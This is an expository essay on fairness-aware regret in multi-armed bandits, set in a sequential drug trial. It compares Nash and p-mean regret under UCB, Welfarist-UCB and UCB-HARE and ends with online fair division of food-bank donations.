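Suppose a drug trial has k drugs for a condition and T patients who arrive one at a time. Each patient gets one drug, a doctor records how well it worked, and the results so far guide the choice for the next patient. Drug i has an average benefit μᵢ between 0 and 1, unknown at the start, and μ* is the average benefit of the best drug. The example comes from a 1933 paper by William Thompson. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses it to study what happens when the geometric mean replaces the average.

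Trying an unproven drug on an early patient usually makes that patient worse off and helps later patients, so whether it is worth doing depends on the exponent p.

As in the solar programme, each place in the queue counts as one person. The utility of patient t, written uₜ, is the expected benefit at place t, averaged over the earlier patients' results and any random choices the algorithm makes. Someone with an even chance of getting a drug with average benefit 0.8 or one with average benefit 0.2 has a utility of 0.5, however the treatment turns out. Zero means no benefit. No drug is assumed to have a negative average benefit, though a drug that helps on average can still harm some patients. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, defend this assumption by arguing that drugs typically pass a safety screening before such a trial.

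### Average regret and Nash regret

The usual way to judge the trial is by average regret, the best drug's average benefit minus the patients' average utility:

R = μ* − (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) / T

Barman and colleagues use the geometric mean instead and call the result Nash regret:

NR = μ* − (u₁ × u₂ × … × u_T)^(1/T)

Suppose the best drug always works, and 100 of 10,000 patients get a useless drug while the rest get the best one. Average regret is only 0.01, but Nash regret is 1, the worst possible value. For the hardest sets of drugs, the lowest achievable average regret is of order √(k/T) (a constant times that quantity). With k = 10 drugs and T = 1,000,000 patients, √(k/T) is about 0.003, so about 3,000 patients could get a useless drug without pushing average regret above that order. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* also criticizes average regret because an algorithm can have a nearly optimal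 value after giving many early patients an expected benefit of zero.

Nash regret is much lower if the worst-off patients get even a small benefit. If the 100 patients had a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the geometric mean would be 0.977, so Nash regret would be 0.023, compared with an average regret of 0.009. The two measures differ dramatically only when somebody's utility is extremely close to zero.

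### How the standard rule fails

The standard method for keeping average regret low is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each drug's observed average benefit, and the next patient gets the drug with the highest total:

UCBᵢ = μ̂ᵢ + √(2 log T / nᵢ)

Here μ̂ᵢ is the average benefit observed so far from drug i, nᵢ is the number of patients who have had it, and log is the natural logarithm. A drug's bonus shrinks each time someone takes it, so a drug that has done badly comes back into use from time to time, once the better drug's bonus has shrunk enough.

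A trial has 120 patients and two drugs. One drug always works, and the other has an average benefit of (2e)^(−120), which is less than 10⁻⁸⁸. The bad drug will almost certainly never help anyone, so UCB's schedule is predictable. UCB gives the bad drug to patient 1 or 2, then to patients 5, 10, 20, 37 and 71. The average utility (p = 1) is 0.95, but the geometric mean (p = 0) is below 0.0001. The p-mean is 0.90 at p = 0.5 and 0.60 at p = 0.1, so UCB does tolerably well unless p is close to 0 or negative.

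A single patient who is certain to get the bad drug would limit the geometric mean to at most 1/(2e), or about 0.18. That patient's utility would be (2e)^(−120), whose 120th root is 1/(2e), and none of the other patients has a utility above 1. The same limit holds for any T if the bad drug's average benefit is (2e)^(−T).

Barman and colleagues prove a stronger result, which applies whenever T is greater than 25 log T, as it is from 120 patients upwards. If fewer than log T patients got the bad drug, its bonus would always be above √2, or about 1.41. Once half the patients had received the good drug, its total would be 1 + √(4 log T / T), which is less than 1.4, so UCB could not choose it again before returning to the bad drug. At least log T places in the queue are therefore almost certain to get the bad drug, and each has an expected benefit of at most e^(−T). The product of those utilities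 is at most e^(−T log T), its T-th root is 1/T, and Nash regret is at least 1 − 1/T. Krishna and colleagues report the regret as 1 − 1/T, but this is a lower bound. With 120 patients, the bound is 0.992 and the actual regret is above 0.9999.

The example depends on a drug whose benefit shrinks exponentially as the trial grows. If the bad drug's average benefit stays at 0.01, UCB gives it to about 17 of 10,000 patients, and the geometric mean is still about 0.99. For any fixed set of drugs that all do some good, UCB's Nash regret goes to zero as T grows. But UCB has no guarantee that covers every possible set of drugs. This matters because drugs that do nothing are common in trials, and if even one patient is certain to get such a drug, the geometric mean is exactly 0.

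### Random exploration and a different bonus

The Nash Confidence Bound algorithm of Barman and colleagues begins with a long period of random choice. Each of the first

16 √(kT log T / log k)

patients gets a drug picked uniformly at random. No patient in this phase is certain to get a useless drug, and each has a utility of at least μ*/k, because the best drug comes up with probability 1/k. In the two-drug example that means about 0.5 each, where UCB leaves six patients with practically nothing.

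After this phase, each patient gets the drug with the highest value of

NCBᵢ = μ̂ᵢ + 4 √(μ̂ᵢ log T / nᵢ)

The bonus now depends on the observed average, so a drug that has done little good gets a small bonus. In a trial with a million patients, a drug with an observed average of 0.01 after 1,000 uses gets a bonus of 0.17 under UCB but 0.05 here. A drug that has never worked gets no bonus, and no patient receives it again. The smaller bonus is justified because benefits between 0 and 1 with a very low average can't vary much, so 1,000 observations estimate a low average more precisely than a middling one.

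The proof bounds the loss in each phase. If a fraction f of the patients have utility μ*/k and everyone else has μ*, the geometric mean is μ* × k^(−f), which is at least roughly μ* × (1 − f log k). With the exploration length above, f log k is 16 √(k log k log T / T). In the second phase, a drug used m times falls short of the best by an amount of order √(log T / m), since a larger shortfall would have shown up in the results. Over m patients the losses add up to about √(m log T). The sum over all k drugs is largest when each gets an equal share of patients, and dividing that sum by T gives a loss of order √(k log T / T).

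This argument works only if the shortfalls are small compared with μ*, because the geometric mean depends on ratios. If μ* is very small, the estimates may not be accurate enough to ensure this. But regret cannot be larger than μ*, so it is still within the bound.

The two phases together give a Nash regret of order √(k log k log T / T). A refined version reduces this to √(k log T / T) by ending the exploration as soon as one drug's total observed benefit passes a threshold. No algorithm can do much better, because Nash regret is never below average regret, which cannot be guaranteed to be below order √(k/T). Replacing the average with the geometric mean therefore raises the order of the achievable regret by at most a factor of √(log T). The same bound covers every exponent p between 0 and 1, because regret falls as p rises.

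These guarantees are nearly useless for a trial of realistic size. With ten drugs and 10,000 patients, the prescribed exploration phase is longer than the trial. With a million patients, it uses about 124,000 of them. If only one of the ten drugs works, those patients have a utility of 0.1 each, and even with perfect choices afterwards the geometric mean is about 0.75, against an average of 0.89. The refined version has a better rate, but its proven bound has a constant of 3,000, so with ten drugs the bound drops below 1 only at about two billion patients. The constants come from the proof, and an algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the result is about rates and isn't a trial protocol.

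### Why logarithms do not help

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, but Barman and colleagues give two reasons why running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the logarithms of the observed benefits fails. Logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily far below zero, and the usual guarantees get worse as the range of the observations grows. If a drug either cures a patient (1) or doesn't (0), one failure gives a logarithm of minus infinity.

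Their other reason is that a bound on the difference in logarithms gives a bound only on the ratio of benefits, not on the difference between them. This matters little when benefits are at most 1, since an algorithm that gets within 10 percent of μ* is also within 0.1 of it.

A further problem is that the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Suppose one drug always gives a benefit of 0.5, while another gives 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 0.55, so it gives a patient more utility as the trial defines it. But its average logarithm is −0.86, against −0.69 for the first, so an algorithm that worked with logarithms would settle on the worse drug.

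### Ordinary UCB after exploration

Krishna and colleagues showed that one can still use UCB by starting with uniform exploration and assuming that every drug has some minimum average benefit. This assumption excludes the two-drug example and nearly every other case. Even with only two drugs, the required minimum is above 1, which is impossible, unless the trial has more than a billion patients.

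Sarkar and colleagues removed the assumption in 2025 by making the length of exploration depend on the results. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, first assigns the k drugs in random order within each block of k patients. It switches to ordinary UCB once one drug's benefit is clearly above zero and that drug has had enough trials relative to its estimated benefit. The Nash regret is of order √(k log T log k / T) when the spread of outcomes is fixed, and patients' results may be negative or follow a bell curve.

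The stopping rule makes the special bonus unnecessary. UCB fails when its bonus is so large that a useless drug can outrank the best one. After n uses the bonus is of order √(log T / n), so it is safely below μ* once each drug has had a number of trials proportional to log T / μ*². Exploration ends at about that point. With ten drugs, a million patients and a best drug that always works, exploration takes between about 4,400 and 17,700 patients, compared with the 124,000 above. It takes four times as many if the best drug has an average benefit of 0.5, so the method works best when one of the drugs is very good.

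In simulations with 50 options whose success rates lay between 0.005 and 1, Welfarist-UCB's Nash regret fell faster than the Nash Confidence Bound algorithm's. Because this range excludes the nearly useless drugs that cause the problem, the simulations mostly compare how efficiently the two algorithms explore.

### Treatments that share features

Testing every treatment separately is impractical when there are thousands of possible combinations of drugs, doses and timings. In a linear bandit problem, d numbers describe each treatment, and its expected benefit is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The weights are the same for all treatments, so a result for one gives information about the others.

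Sawarni, Pal and Barman (2023), in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits*, gave the first Nash regret bounds for this problem. Uniform exploration no longer protects early patients, because if only one of 10,000 treatments works, choosing uniformly at random gives an expected utility of μ*/10,000. The paper instead uses a lottery over at most d + 1 treatments, whose average description is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of all possible mixtures of treatments.

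This lottery guarantees an expected benefit b of at least μ*/(d + 1), however many treatments there are. Stretching the ellipsoid by a factor of d around its centre covers every treatment, so the point 1/d of the way from the centre to the best treatment lies inside the original ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is symmetric, so the point the same distance from the centre in the opposite direction also lies inside. The expected benefit at that opposite point is b − (μ* − b)/d, which cannot be negative, so b is at least μ*/(d + 1). Half of the exploration uses this lottery, and the other half uses treatments chosen to be informative.

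When the number of treatments is unlimited, the resulting Nash regret is of order d^(5/4) log T / √T. The best possible average regret is of order d/√T, and Sawarni and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could close the gap. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) closes it except for the logarithm, with a regret of order d log T / √T. This is lower by a factor of d^(1/4), which is 2 for 16 features. The new algorithms keep the exploration lottery but again let the results determine when to stop it, after which any standard optimistic (UCB-type) algorithm can take over. In simulations built from web-search data, they reached a low Nash regret faster than the older algorithm, which was unstable over 10 million rounds. A website could plausibly run that many rounds, but a drug trial could not.

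### Shuffling the queue

All of these results depend on treating each place in the queue as a person. Suppose instead that the trial recruits all T patients first and then draws their places at random. Before the draw, every patient has the same chance of every place, so each one's expected benefit is the average over the queue. In the example with 120 patients, that average is 0.95 under UCB, so the score is 0.95 at every exponent. Nash regret becomes average regret, and UCB no longer fails, even though the treatments are unchanged. Tu and colleagues found the same effect for interchangeable participants.

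One can reply that a trial should be fair to patients whose place in the queue is known. When patient 71 arrives, the doctor can work out that this patient will get a drug that has failed five times out of five, while patient 72 will get one that has never failed. It is little comfort to patient 71 that a random draw might have given them a different place. In most trials, places are not drawn at random, because people arrive when they fall ill, and the first to enrol may be those too sick to wait. If so, treating the queue as random would hide a systematic disadvantage.

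The reply is convincing about the shuffle, but the same reasoning is an objection to Nash regret. At the moment of treatment the doctor knows which drug the patient is about to get, including the outcome of any coin toss the algorithm used. Nash regret fixes the patient's place but still averages over the coin toss, so a small chance of a better drug can raise the geometric mean a lot. Suppose that in the UCB example each patient had a 1 in 120 chance of getting a drug chosen by coin toss, with the schedule otherwise unchanged. The six unlucky patients would still almost certainly get the bad drug, but their expected benefit would rise from practically zero to 1/240, and the geometric mean would rise from below 0.0001 to 0.76. The average would fall slightly, from 0.950 to 0.946.

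Barman and colleagues use a similar device for trials in which nobody knows the number of patients in advance. Their algorithm divides the trial into periods, each twice as long as the last, and in a period of length W it chooses drugs at random throughout with probability 1/W². With ten drugs and a million patients, the proof guarantees up to 2,000 early patients an expected benefit of only one ten-millionth of μ*. If they got only that, the geometric mean would be just 3 percent lower. Nash regret rules out utilities of zero, but in a large trial it still allows an algorithm to give early patients almost no benefit.

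A defender of Nash regret can say that the coin toss gives each patient a real chance at the moment of arrival, while the shuffle has already been settled by then. This is a reason to assess each patient's chances at arrival, but it does not show that a chance of 1 in 240 is worth as much as it counts for in the geometric mean.

### Judging the trial that actually happens

Barman and colleagues compare Nash regret with two stricter variants in an appendix to their paper. One takes the geometric mean of the benefits patients actually experience and averages it over possible runs of the trial. They call this measure unreasonable because even perfect choices can score close to zero. If all 120 patients get the best drug and each has a 90 percent chance of being cured, the chance that all of them recover is about 3 in a million, and if even one does not, the geometric mean is 0.

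The other variant uses the average benefit of the drug each patient actually gets. A patient's bad luck with a good drug no longer affects the result, but being assigned a bad drug by a coin toss does. Regret on this measure is always at least as high as Nash regret and no higher than regret based on experienced benefits. Barman and colleagues stay with Nash regret because it measures each patient's prospects separately, although their analysis of the second phase also holds for the variant based on the drugs given.

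Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, argues for that variant on the grounds that a trial happens only once and there is "no ensemble of parallel runs to average over". Shuffling the queue doesn't change the score under this variant, because the geometric mean of the drugs given is the same in any order. The small random chance that raised UCB's score barely helps either, since several patients still get the bad drug in nearly every run.

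Ghosh's result assumes that every drug has an average benefit above some positive minimum. Without this assumption the task is impossible, as Sawarni and colleagues had also noted, because an algorithm has to try each drug to learn whether it works, and a single use of a completely useless drug brings the score for that run to 0. Under the assumption, Ghosh proves a regret bound of order √(k log T / T), the same as for Nash regret, plus a term of order k log T log(1/μ_min) / T, where μ_min is the minimum. Because the dependence on μ_min is logarithmic, lowering the minimum from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples this term. With a minimum of (2e)^(−T), as in the UCB example, log(1/μ_min) grows in proportion to T and the bound is too large to be useful.

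Ghosh adds that Nash regret itself doesn't need this minimum, because averaging over possible runs reduces the effect of a useless drug. That is true only if the algorithm randomizes who gets the drug. Ghosh's own algorithm explores the drugs in a fixed order, so if one is useless, some patient is certain to get it and the original Nash regret is as bad as it can be.

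## The same trial with stronger protection for the worst-treated patients

Exponents below 0 protect the worst-treated patients more strongly than the geometric mean does. Suppose the best drug in a trial of 100 patients has an average benefit of 0.9, and early experiments leave ten patients with a utility of 0.1 and the other 90 with 0.9.

| p | Welfare | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
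| 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| −∞ | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The last column is p-mean regret, the best drug's average benefit minus the p-mean of the patients' utilities:

Rₚ = μ* − ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + u_Tᵖ) / T)^(1/p)

The p-mean regret is average regret at p = 1 and the Nash regret of Barman and colleagues at p = 0. Each patient is still represented by a place in the queue and the expected benefit at that place, so shuffling the queue would again make the regret equal to average regret for every p.

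When p is negative, small utilities become large numbers in the sum. At p = −1, each of the ten badly treated patients contributes 10 and each of the others about 1.1, so the ten count for as much as the other 90. At p = −2, they count for nine times as much as the 90. Even if the 90 benefited without limit, the score at p = −2 would be only 0.32. Raising the utility of the ten from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, with the other 90 unchanged, would bring the score to 0.53.

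*Price of Fairness in Bandits* is only partly correct in describing such a loss as one that later rounds cannot offset. Better outcomes for later patients cannot offset it, but a larger number of later patients can. If the trial continues and every further patient has a utility of 0.9, the ten become a smaller share of the total and the regret falls. Reducing the regret to 0.1 takes 640 patients in all at p = −1, about 3,000 at p = −2 and about 736,000 at p = −5. At the egalitarian extreme, no number of patients is enough.

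### Two algorithms that explore uniformly

Krishna and colleagues gave the first guarantees for negative exponents. Their method, Explore-then-UCB, explores uniformly and then runs UCB. They assume that every drug has a minimum average benefit, which limits how much any one patient can add to the sum. With ten drugs, that minimum falls below 1 only once a trial has about 160 billion patients.

The regret is of order k^(3/4) / T^(1/4) for p between −1 and 0, and √k / T^(1/(4|p|)) for p of −1 or less. The second bound shrinks slowly as the trial grows. Halving it takes 256 times as many patients at p = −2 and about a million times as many at p = −5, compared with four times as many at a rate of 1/√T.

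Sarkar and colleagues reject one defence of the minimum, which is that it tends to 0 as T grows and so excludes nothing in the limit. They say the same reasoning would make a regret that falls like 1/T^(1/4) as good as one that falls like 1/√T, since both tend to 0.

Their own algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, does without the minimum. If σ is a known limit on the spread of patients' results (1/2 is enough for benefits between 0 and 1), its regret for negative p is of order

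σ k^((|p|+1)/2) / √T

up to a logarithmic factor, and a further factor of |p| when p is below −1. The dependence on T is now the same as for average regret, but the dependence on the number of drugs gets much worse as p falls.

The power of k comes from the exploration phase. If only one drug works, a patient who gets a random drug has a utility of μ*/k and so counts k^|p| times as much in the sum as a patient who gets the best drug. Telling the drugs apart takes about σ²/μ*² patients per drug, or kσ²/μ*² in all. Multiplying this number of patients by their weight k^|p| and dividing by T gives a loss, relative to μ*, of order k^(|p|+1) σ² / (μ*² T). The regret is μ* times this loss, so it grows as μ* shrinks, but it can never exceed μ*. The worst case is the μ* at which these two bounds are equal, which gives regret of the order stated above.

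Welfarist-UCB also explores for longer as p falls below −1, because its stopping rule requires more tests of each drug. At p = −5, it explores for roughly 19 times as long as at p = −1. The extra tests give the more accurate estimates that the proof needs when |p| is large, because a drug that falls short of the best by a small fraction x raises a patient's term in the sum by about |p|x. The longer exploration is awkward because it puts more patients in the phase where patients fare worst.

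### Why some of the cost is unavoidable

Sarkar and colleagues suspected that strong fairness inherently increases regret, but their only lower bound was the one for average regret, of order σ√(k/T), so it was unclear whether the extra powers of k came from the problem or from exploring uniformly. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* settled this for any fixed negative p in July 2026. The best achievable regret is of order σ k^(|p|/2) / √T, up to logarithms, for p below −1, and stays at σ√(k/T) for p between −1 and 0.

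So moving from the average to p = −1 multiplies the regret rate by at most logarithmic factors. Below −1, each further decrease of 1 in p multiplies the regret by √k. Uniform exploration had added one unnecessary factor of √k for p below −1.

The lower bound comes from a trial in which one drug has average benefit μ and the other k − 1 do nothing. Results are normally distributed around these averages with standard deviation σ. A patient's utility is μ times the chance of getting the good drug. Before any results come in, an algorithm has no information about which drug works, but it may happen to favour the good one, so the proof averages over all k possible positions of that drug. The first patient's average chance of getting it is 1/k, so for at least one position the chance is at most 1/k.

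To do better than guessing, the algorithm needs information about which drug is good. Information theory gives the minimum amount for a chance s:

s log(ks) + (1 − s) log(k(1 − s) / (k − 1))

With ten drugs, this is 0 for a chance of 0.1, about 0.04 for a chance of 0.2, and about 0.51 for a chance of 0.5.

The algorithm also learns slowly. A useless drug gives the same distribution of results whichever other drug is the good one, so in this proof only uses of the good drug raise the limit on what the algorithm can learn. A patient with chance s of getting the good drug raises that limit by at most λs, where λ = μ²/(2σ²). The algorithm therefore learns little while this chance is low, which keeps the chance low. With ten drugs, μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, no algorithm can reach an even chance of giving the good drug, averaged over which drug is good, before about 80 patients.

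Raising a patient's chance of getting the best drug from 1/k to 2/k takes about 0.4/k of information, and each patient supplies about λ/k. Both amounts shrink in proportion as the number of drugs k grows, so on the order of 1/λ patients must have a chance of order 1/k, however many drugs there are. Each of these patients counts about k^|p| times as much in the sum as a well-treated patient, so the relative loss is of order k^|p| σ² / (μ² T). Regret again cannot exceed μ, and the worst case is μ = σ√(k^|p| / T), which gives a regret of order σ k^(|p|/2) / √T.

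Uniform exploration has an extra √k because it keeps about k times as many patients at a chance of 1/k. For p between −1 and 0, the new bound is weaker than the one for average regret, so the older bound applies.

The exponent affects this argument only through the penalty for a low chance, so the paper also states the inequality for any penalty that falls as the chance rises. This more general inequality could give lower bounds for other welfare functions and learning problems.

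### Pairing a risky choice with a safe one

The algorithm that reaches this limit is UCB-HARE (Harmonic Anchored Rank Exploration). It tests some drugs much more often than others, and it gives about half the patients the safest drug found so far while it searches for a better one.

It starts by ranking the k drugs at random. It then goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at each number it tests the drugs whose ranks divide that number. With five drugs, the order of ranks begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 5. Rank 2 comes up half as often as rank 1, and rank 5 a fifth as often. This is called the harmonic schedule, after the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on.

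Patients arrive in pairs. One patient in each pair gets the drug on the schedule. The other gets the "anchor", the drug whose observed average is highest after subtracting an allowance for uncertainty:

μ̂ᵢ − σ√(2L / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of patients who have had drug i, and L is a logarithmic factor. A drug qualifies only if this figure is above zero, which makes it very likely that the drug does some good. Until one qualifies, both patients get the scheduled drug. The first anchor may be mediocre, but once the best drug has been tested enough, any anchor is very likely to have at least three quarters of the best drug's average benefit.

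A fair coin decides which patient in each pair gets which drug. If the scheduled drug always went to the first patient, every odd-numbered place in the queue would have only a 1/k chance of getting the best drug until exploration ended. The coin gives both places an equal chance of getting the anchor.

Exploration ends once there is an anchor and every drug has been tested enough times relative to the anchor's guaranteed benefit. Ordinary UCB then chooses the drugs. The tests have made its uncertainty bonuses small enough that, with high probability, it never picks a drug whose average benefit is less than half the best drug's.

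The uneven schedule helps because the anchor can appear before the algorithm has tested everything. After one period of some fixed length, the top-ranked drug has had enough tests, after two periods the top two have, and so on. Because the ranking is random, the chance that the best drug is among the first j is j/k. The expected benefit therefore climbs through values proportional to 1/k, 2/k, 3/k and so on, instead of staying at 1/k until the end. The total penalty is proportional to

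k^|p| × (1 + 1/2^|p| + 1/3^|p| + … + 1/k^|p|)

If |p| is above 1, the sum in brackets stays below a fixed number however many drugs there are, so the penalty is of order k^|p|. If |p| is below 1, the sum grows like k^(1−|p|) and the penalty is of order k. This is why the rate changes at p = −1. When p is below −1, the first few steps of the climb account for most of the penalty, and no algorithm can avoid them.

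The number of tests each drug needs depends on μ*, which is unknown. If the algorithm knew that number, it could finish testing one drug before starting the next. The harmonic schedule works for any value of μ*, but it makes each period longer by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.9 for ten drugs.

### One trial under both algorithms

Suppose a trial has a million patients and ten drugs, one of which always works while the rest never do. Let σ = 1/2, and let UCB-HARE's allowed failure probability be one in a million. Because each drug either always or never works, the results are predictable enough to work out what each algorithm does.

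Welfarist-UCB explores for about 9,600 patients when p is −1 or more, 32,000 at p = −2 and 180,000 at p = −5. Each of these patients has a utility of 0.1. UCB-HARE explores for about 16,000 patients whatever the value of p, but the good drug becomes the anchor after only 17 uses, which happens within the first 524 patients wherever the drug is in the ranking. From then until exploration ends, each patient has a utility of 0.55, because they are equally likely to get the anchor or a scheduled drug that works one time in ten.

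| p | Welfarist-UCB | UCB-HARE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| −5 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| −∞ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The longer exploration at strict exponents explains only part of the difference. If Welfarist-UCB always stopped exploring after 9,600 patients, it would still score only 0.72 at p = −2 and 0.25 at p = −5. The larger cause is that it keeps patients at 0.1 for the whole exploration phase.

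UCB-HARE still gives about 7,300 patients a useless drug, not far below the 8,600 under Welfarist-UCB at p = −1. It scores high largely because it spreads the risk, so that hardly any patient has a 90% chance of getting a useless drug. Ghosh's objection to averaging over possible runs applies here too. If the score were based on the drugs patients actually got, both algorithms would score 0 at every p of 0 or less.

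### Simulations

In simulations by Sarkar and colleagues, Welfarist-UCB's regret fell faster than Explore-then-UCB's at p = 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The simulations used 50 options, with average rewards drawn uniformly between 10 and 1,000. Individual rewards varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 20. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* used the same set-up to compare both algorithms with UCB-HARE over a million rounds, averaging the results of 50 runs. UCB-HARE's regret fell fastest of the three at p = −0.5, −2 and −20. In a separate comparison of p values from −1 to −20, its regret rose as p fell.

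This set-up suits uniform exploration. A randomly chosen option has an average reward of about 505, roughly half that of the best option, so early participants get far more than the 1/k share that the theory relies on.

Another simulation comes closer to the hard case. Five of its 200 options had average rewards of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and the rest had 10. Over 5,000 rounds at p = −2, Welfarist-UCB's expected reward stayed at about 25 throughout its exploration phase, while UCB-HARE's rose in steps as it found better anchors. The paper calls this run representative, but it used only one random ranking. The steps come at different times under other rankings, so the run does not show the expected benefit at each place in the queue.

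The paper also compared tests with 10 options and tests with 100. One option had an average reward of 1,000, a group had 950 and the others had 10, with a standard deviation of only 1. In 50 runs of up to a million rounds, Welfarist-UCB and UCB-HARE performed similarly at p = −1. At p = −2 and −5, Welfarist-UCB's regret tended to stay near its starting value, while UCB-HARE did better. At p = −10 and −20, both regret curves flattened, though UCB-HARE's kept improving for longer.

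These results support the new algorithm, but they barely test the rate k^(|p|/2) / √T. UCB-HARE's guarantee has a second term, of order μ* k^|p| / T for p below −1, which remains even if a single test reveals how good an option is. The √T term becomes the larger one only in long trials with noisy results. With 100 options, a best reward of 1,000, a standard deviation of 1 and p = −2, that takes about 85 billion rounds, ignoring constants, and the simulation stopped at a million. Simulating drugs that cure some patients and not others would be a better test, because their results are much noisier.

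### How many patients strong protection takes

Setting each bound equal to 0.1 gives a rough estimate of how many patients a trial needs. With ten drugs, the best rate for p below −1 gives about 100 × 10^|p| patients. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the factor of |p| in Welfarist-UCB's bound.

| p | Explore-then-UCB | Welfarist-UCB | UCB-HARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
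| −2 | 10¹² | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| −3 | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 100,000 |
| −5 | 10³⁰ | 100 million | 10 million |

The real requirements could be much larger, because the constants in the proofs also grow with |p|. One constant in the analysis of UCB-HARE is 34 × 4^|p|, or about 35,000 at p = −5. The figures are more useful for comparing exponents than for planning a trial.

They do suggest that a planner with a low exponent should test fewer drugs. Going from ten drugs to five cuts the required number of patients by a factor of eight at p = −3, but only by half for p between −1 and 1. The planner has to weigh this saving against the risk of leaving out the best drug. Regret does not include that risk, because it compares the algorithm only with the best drug in the trial.

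When treatments share d measurable features, the penalty can depend on the number of features instead of the number of treatments. Sarkar and colleagues proved a regret bound of order d^(1+|p|/2) / √T for negative p, again ignoring logarithms and, when p is below −1, a factor of |p|. With 16 features and p = −2, the bound is 32 times as high as at p = 0, including the factor of |p|. It does not grow if the trial adds thousands more combinations of the same features.

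In the lower bound's hardest case, the best drug's benefit shrinks as T grows, so the bound does not describe how regret changes for a fixed set of drugs as the trial gets longer. With ten drugs, a million patients, p = −2 and σ = 1/2, the best drug in that case has an average benefit of only 0.005, so no algorithm's regret can exceed 0.005. UCB-HARE's guarantee is easiest to interpret for a fixed set of drugs and a fixed exponent. If the best drug always works, the early losses fall roughly in proportion to 1/T, and reaching a regret of 0.1 takes closer to 10 × 10^|p| patients than 100 × 10^|p|, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

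All the guarantees also require that no drug does harm on average. UCB-HARE protects patients by mixing a risky treatment with a safe one, and its proof assumes that the risky one has an average benefit of at least 0. A harmful drug could cancel the benefit of the safe treatment.

At the egalitarian extreme, regret cannot tend to zero, however long the trial is. If only one unknown drug out of ten works, an algorithm cannot guarantee the first patient more than a one-in-ten chance of getting it. The lowest utility is then at most μ*/10, so egalitarian regret is at least 0.9 μ*, even if every later patient gets the best drug.

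Finite exponents can come close to this extreme even in a large trial. Suppose the first of a million patients has a utility of 0.1 and all the others have 1. The score is 0.98 at p = −5, 0.89 at p = −6, 0.40 at p = −10 and 0.20 at p = −20. The low scores are due entirely to the first patient, whom no algorithm could have been sure of treating better.

An exponent can still be useful for comparing algorithms when regret does not vanish, as long as good algorithms score differently from bad ones. At p = −5, the trial with one effective drug scored 0.65 under UCB-HARE and 0.14 under Welfarist-UCB. At p = −∞, both algorithms scored 0.10, the same as giving all million patients a drug at random.

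## Dividing donated goods when the future cannot be predicted

When a lorry of food arrives at a food bank, each soup kitchen can say how useful the load would be, unlike in the drug trial, where the value of the options was unknown. But nobody knows what will arrive next week or who will want it. The food is perishable, so the food bank has to divide it at once and cannot take it back later.

The soup kitchens also stay the same throughout, so the p-mean applies to their final totals. Suppose there are n recipients and the goods are divisible. When good t arrives, recipient i reveals a value vᵢₜ for the whole of it and gets a share xᵢₜ. The recipient's utility is the sum over all goods:

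uᵢ = vᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + vᵢ₃xᵢ₃ + …

Barman, Khan and Maiti (2021), in *Universal and Tight Online Algorithms for Generalized-Mean Welfare*, posed this problem for every exponent up to 1. They judge a rule by its competitive ratio, which is the best p-mean achievable by a planner who sees the whole sequence of goods in advance, divided by the rule's p-mean, for the sequence on which the rule does worst. An imaginary opponent may choose that sequence, setting the values of each good after seeing how the food bank divided the earlier ones.

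At p = 1 the ratio is 1, because giving each good to whoever values it most maximizes the total without any foresight. Barman and colleagues use an example with four recipients and five goods to show that the ratio is above 1 for every lower exponent. The first good is worth 0.5 to A and to B, and the second is worth 0.5 to C and to D. The third is worth 0.5 to one recipient from each pair, say A and C, who share it. B and D then each get a good worth 0.5. A planner with foresight gives A three quarters of the first good and C three quarters of the second, so everyone ends up with 0.625. A food bank that splits the first two goods equally leaves A and C with 0.5 and B and D with 0.75. The average is still 0.625, but the geometric mean is 0.612 and the lowest utility is 0.5. Favouring A from the start would not help, because the opponent would then make B share the third good.

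### Why the food bank must know the totals

The loss in that example is small. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can be enormous if the food bank knows nothing about the recipients' future values. In its example, the first good is worth 1 to everyone. However the food bank divides it, someone gets at most 1/n of it, and the opponent makes every later good worthless to that recipient. The second good is worth vastly more than the first to everyone else. One of them gets at most 1/(n − 1) of it, and all later goods are then worthless to that recipient too. The pattern repeats until no recipients are left.

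A planner with foresight gives each good to the recipient who is about to drop out. A food bank without foresight may give the recipients only 1/n, 1/(n − 1), 1/(n − 2) and so on of what the planner would have given them. The geometric mean of these fractions is close to e/n, so with 10,000 recipients the loss is a factor of about 3,700. When p is negative, the score depends mostly on the first recipient to drop out, and the loss is close to a factor of n. Splitting every good equally, regardless of its value to each recipient, never loses more than a factor of n, so for p of 0 or less no rule can guarantee a much better result than an equal split.

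The example works only because the recipients' totals differ greatly and the food bank doesn't know them. Barman and colleagues therefore assume that each recipient's values for all the goods add up to 1. A utility of 0.1 then means that a recipient got a tenth of the value it would have got from receiving everything.

At p = 0 this rescaling does not change the ranking of allocations, because multiplying one recipient's utility by a constant multiplies every allocation's score by the same factor. At other exponents it can change the ranking. After rescaling, a kitchen that feeds a thousand people and one that feeds ten count as equally well off if each gets a tenth of what it could have used.

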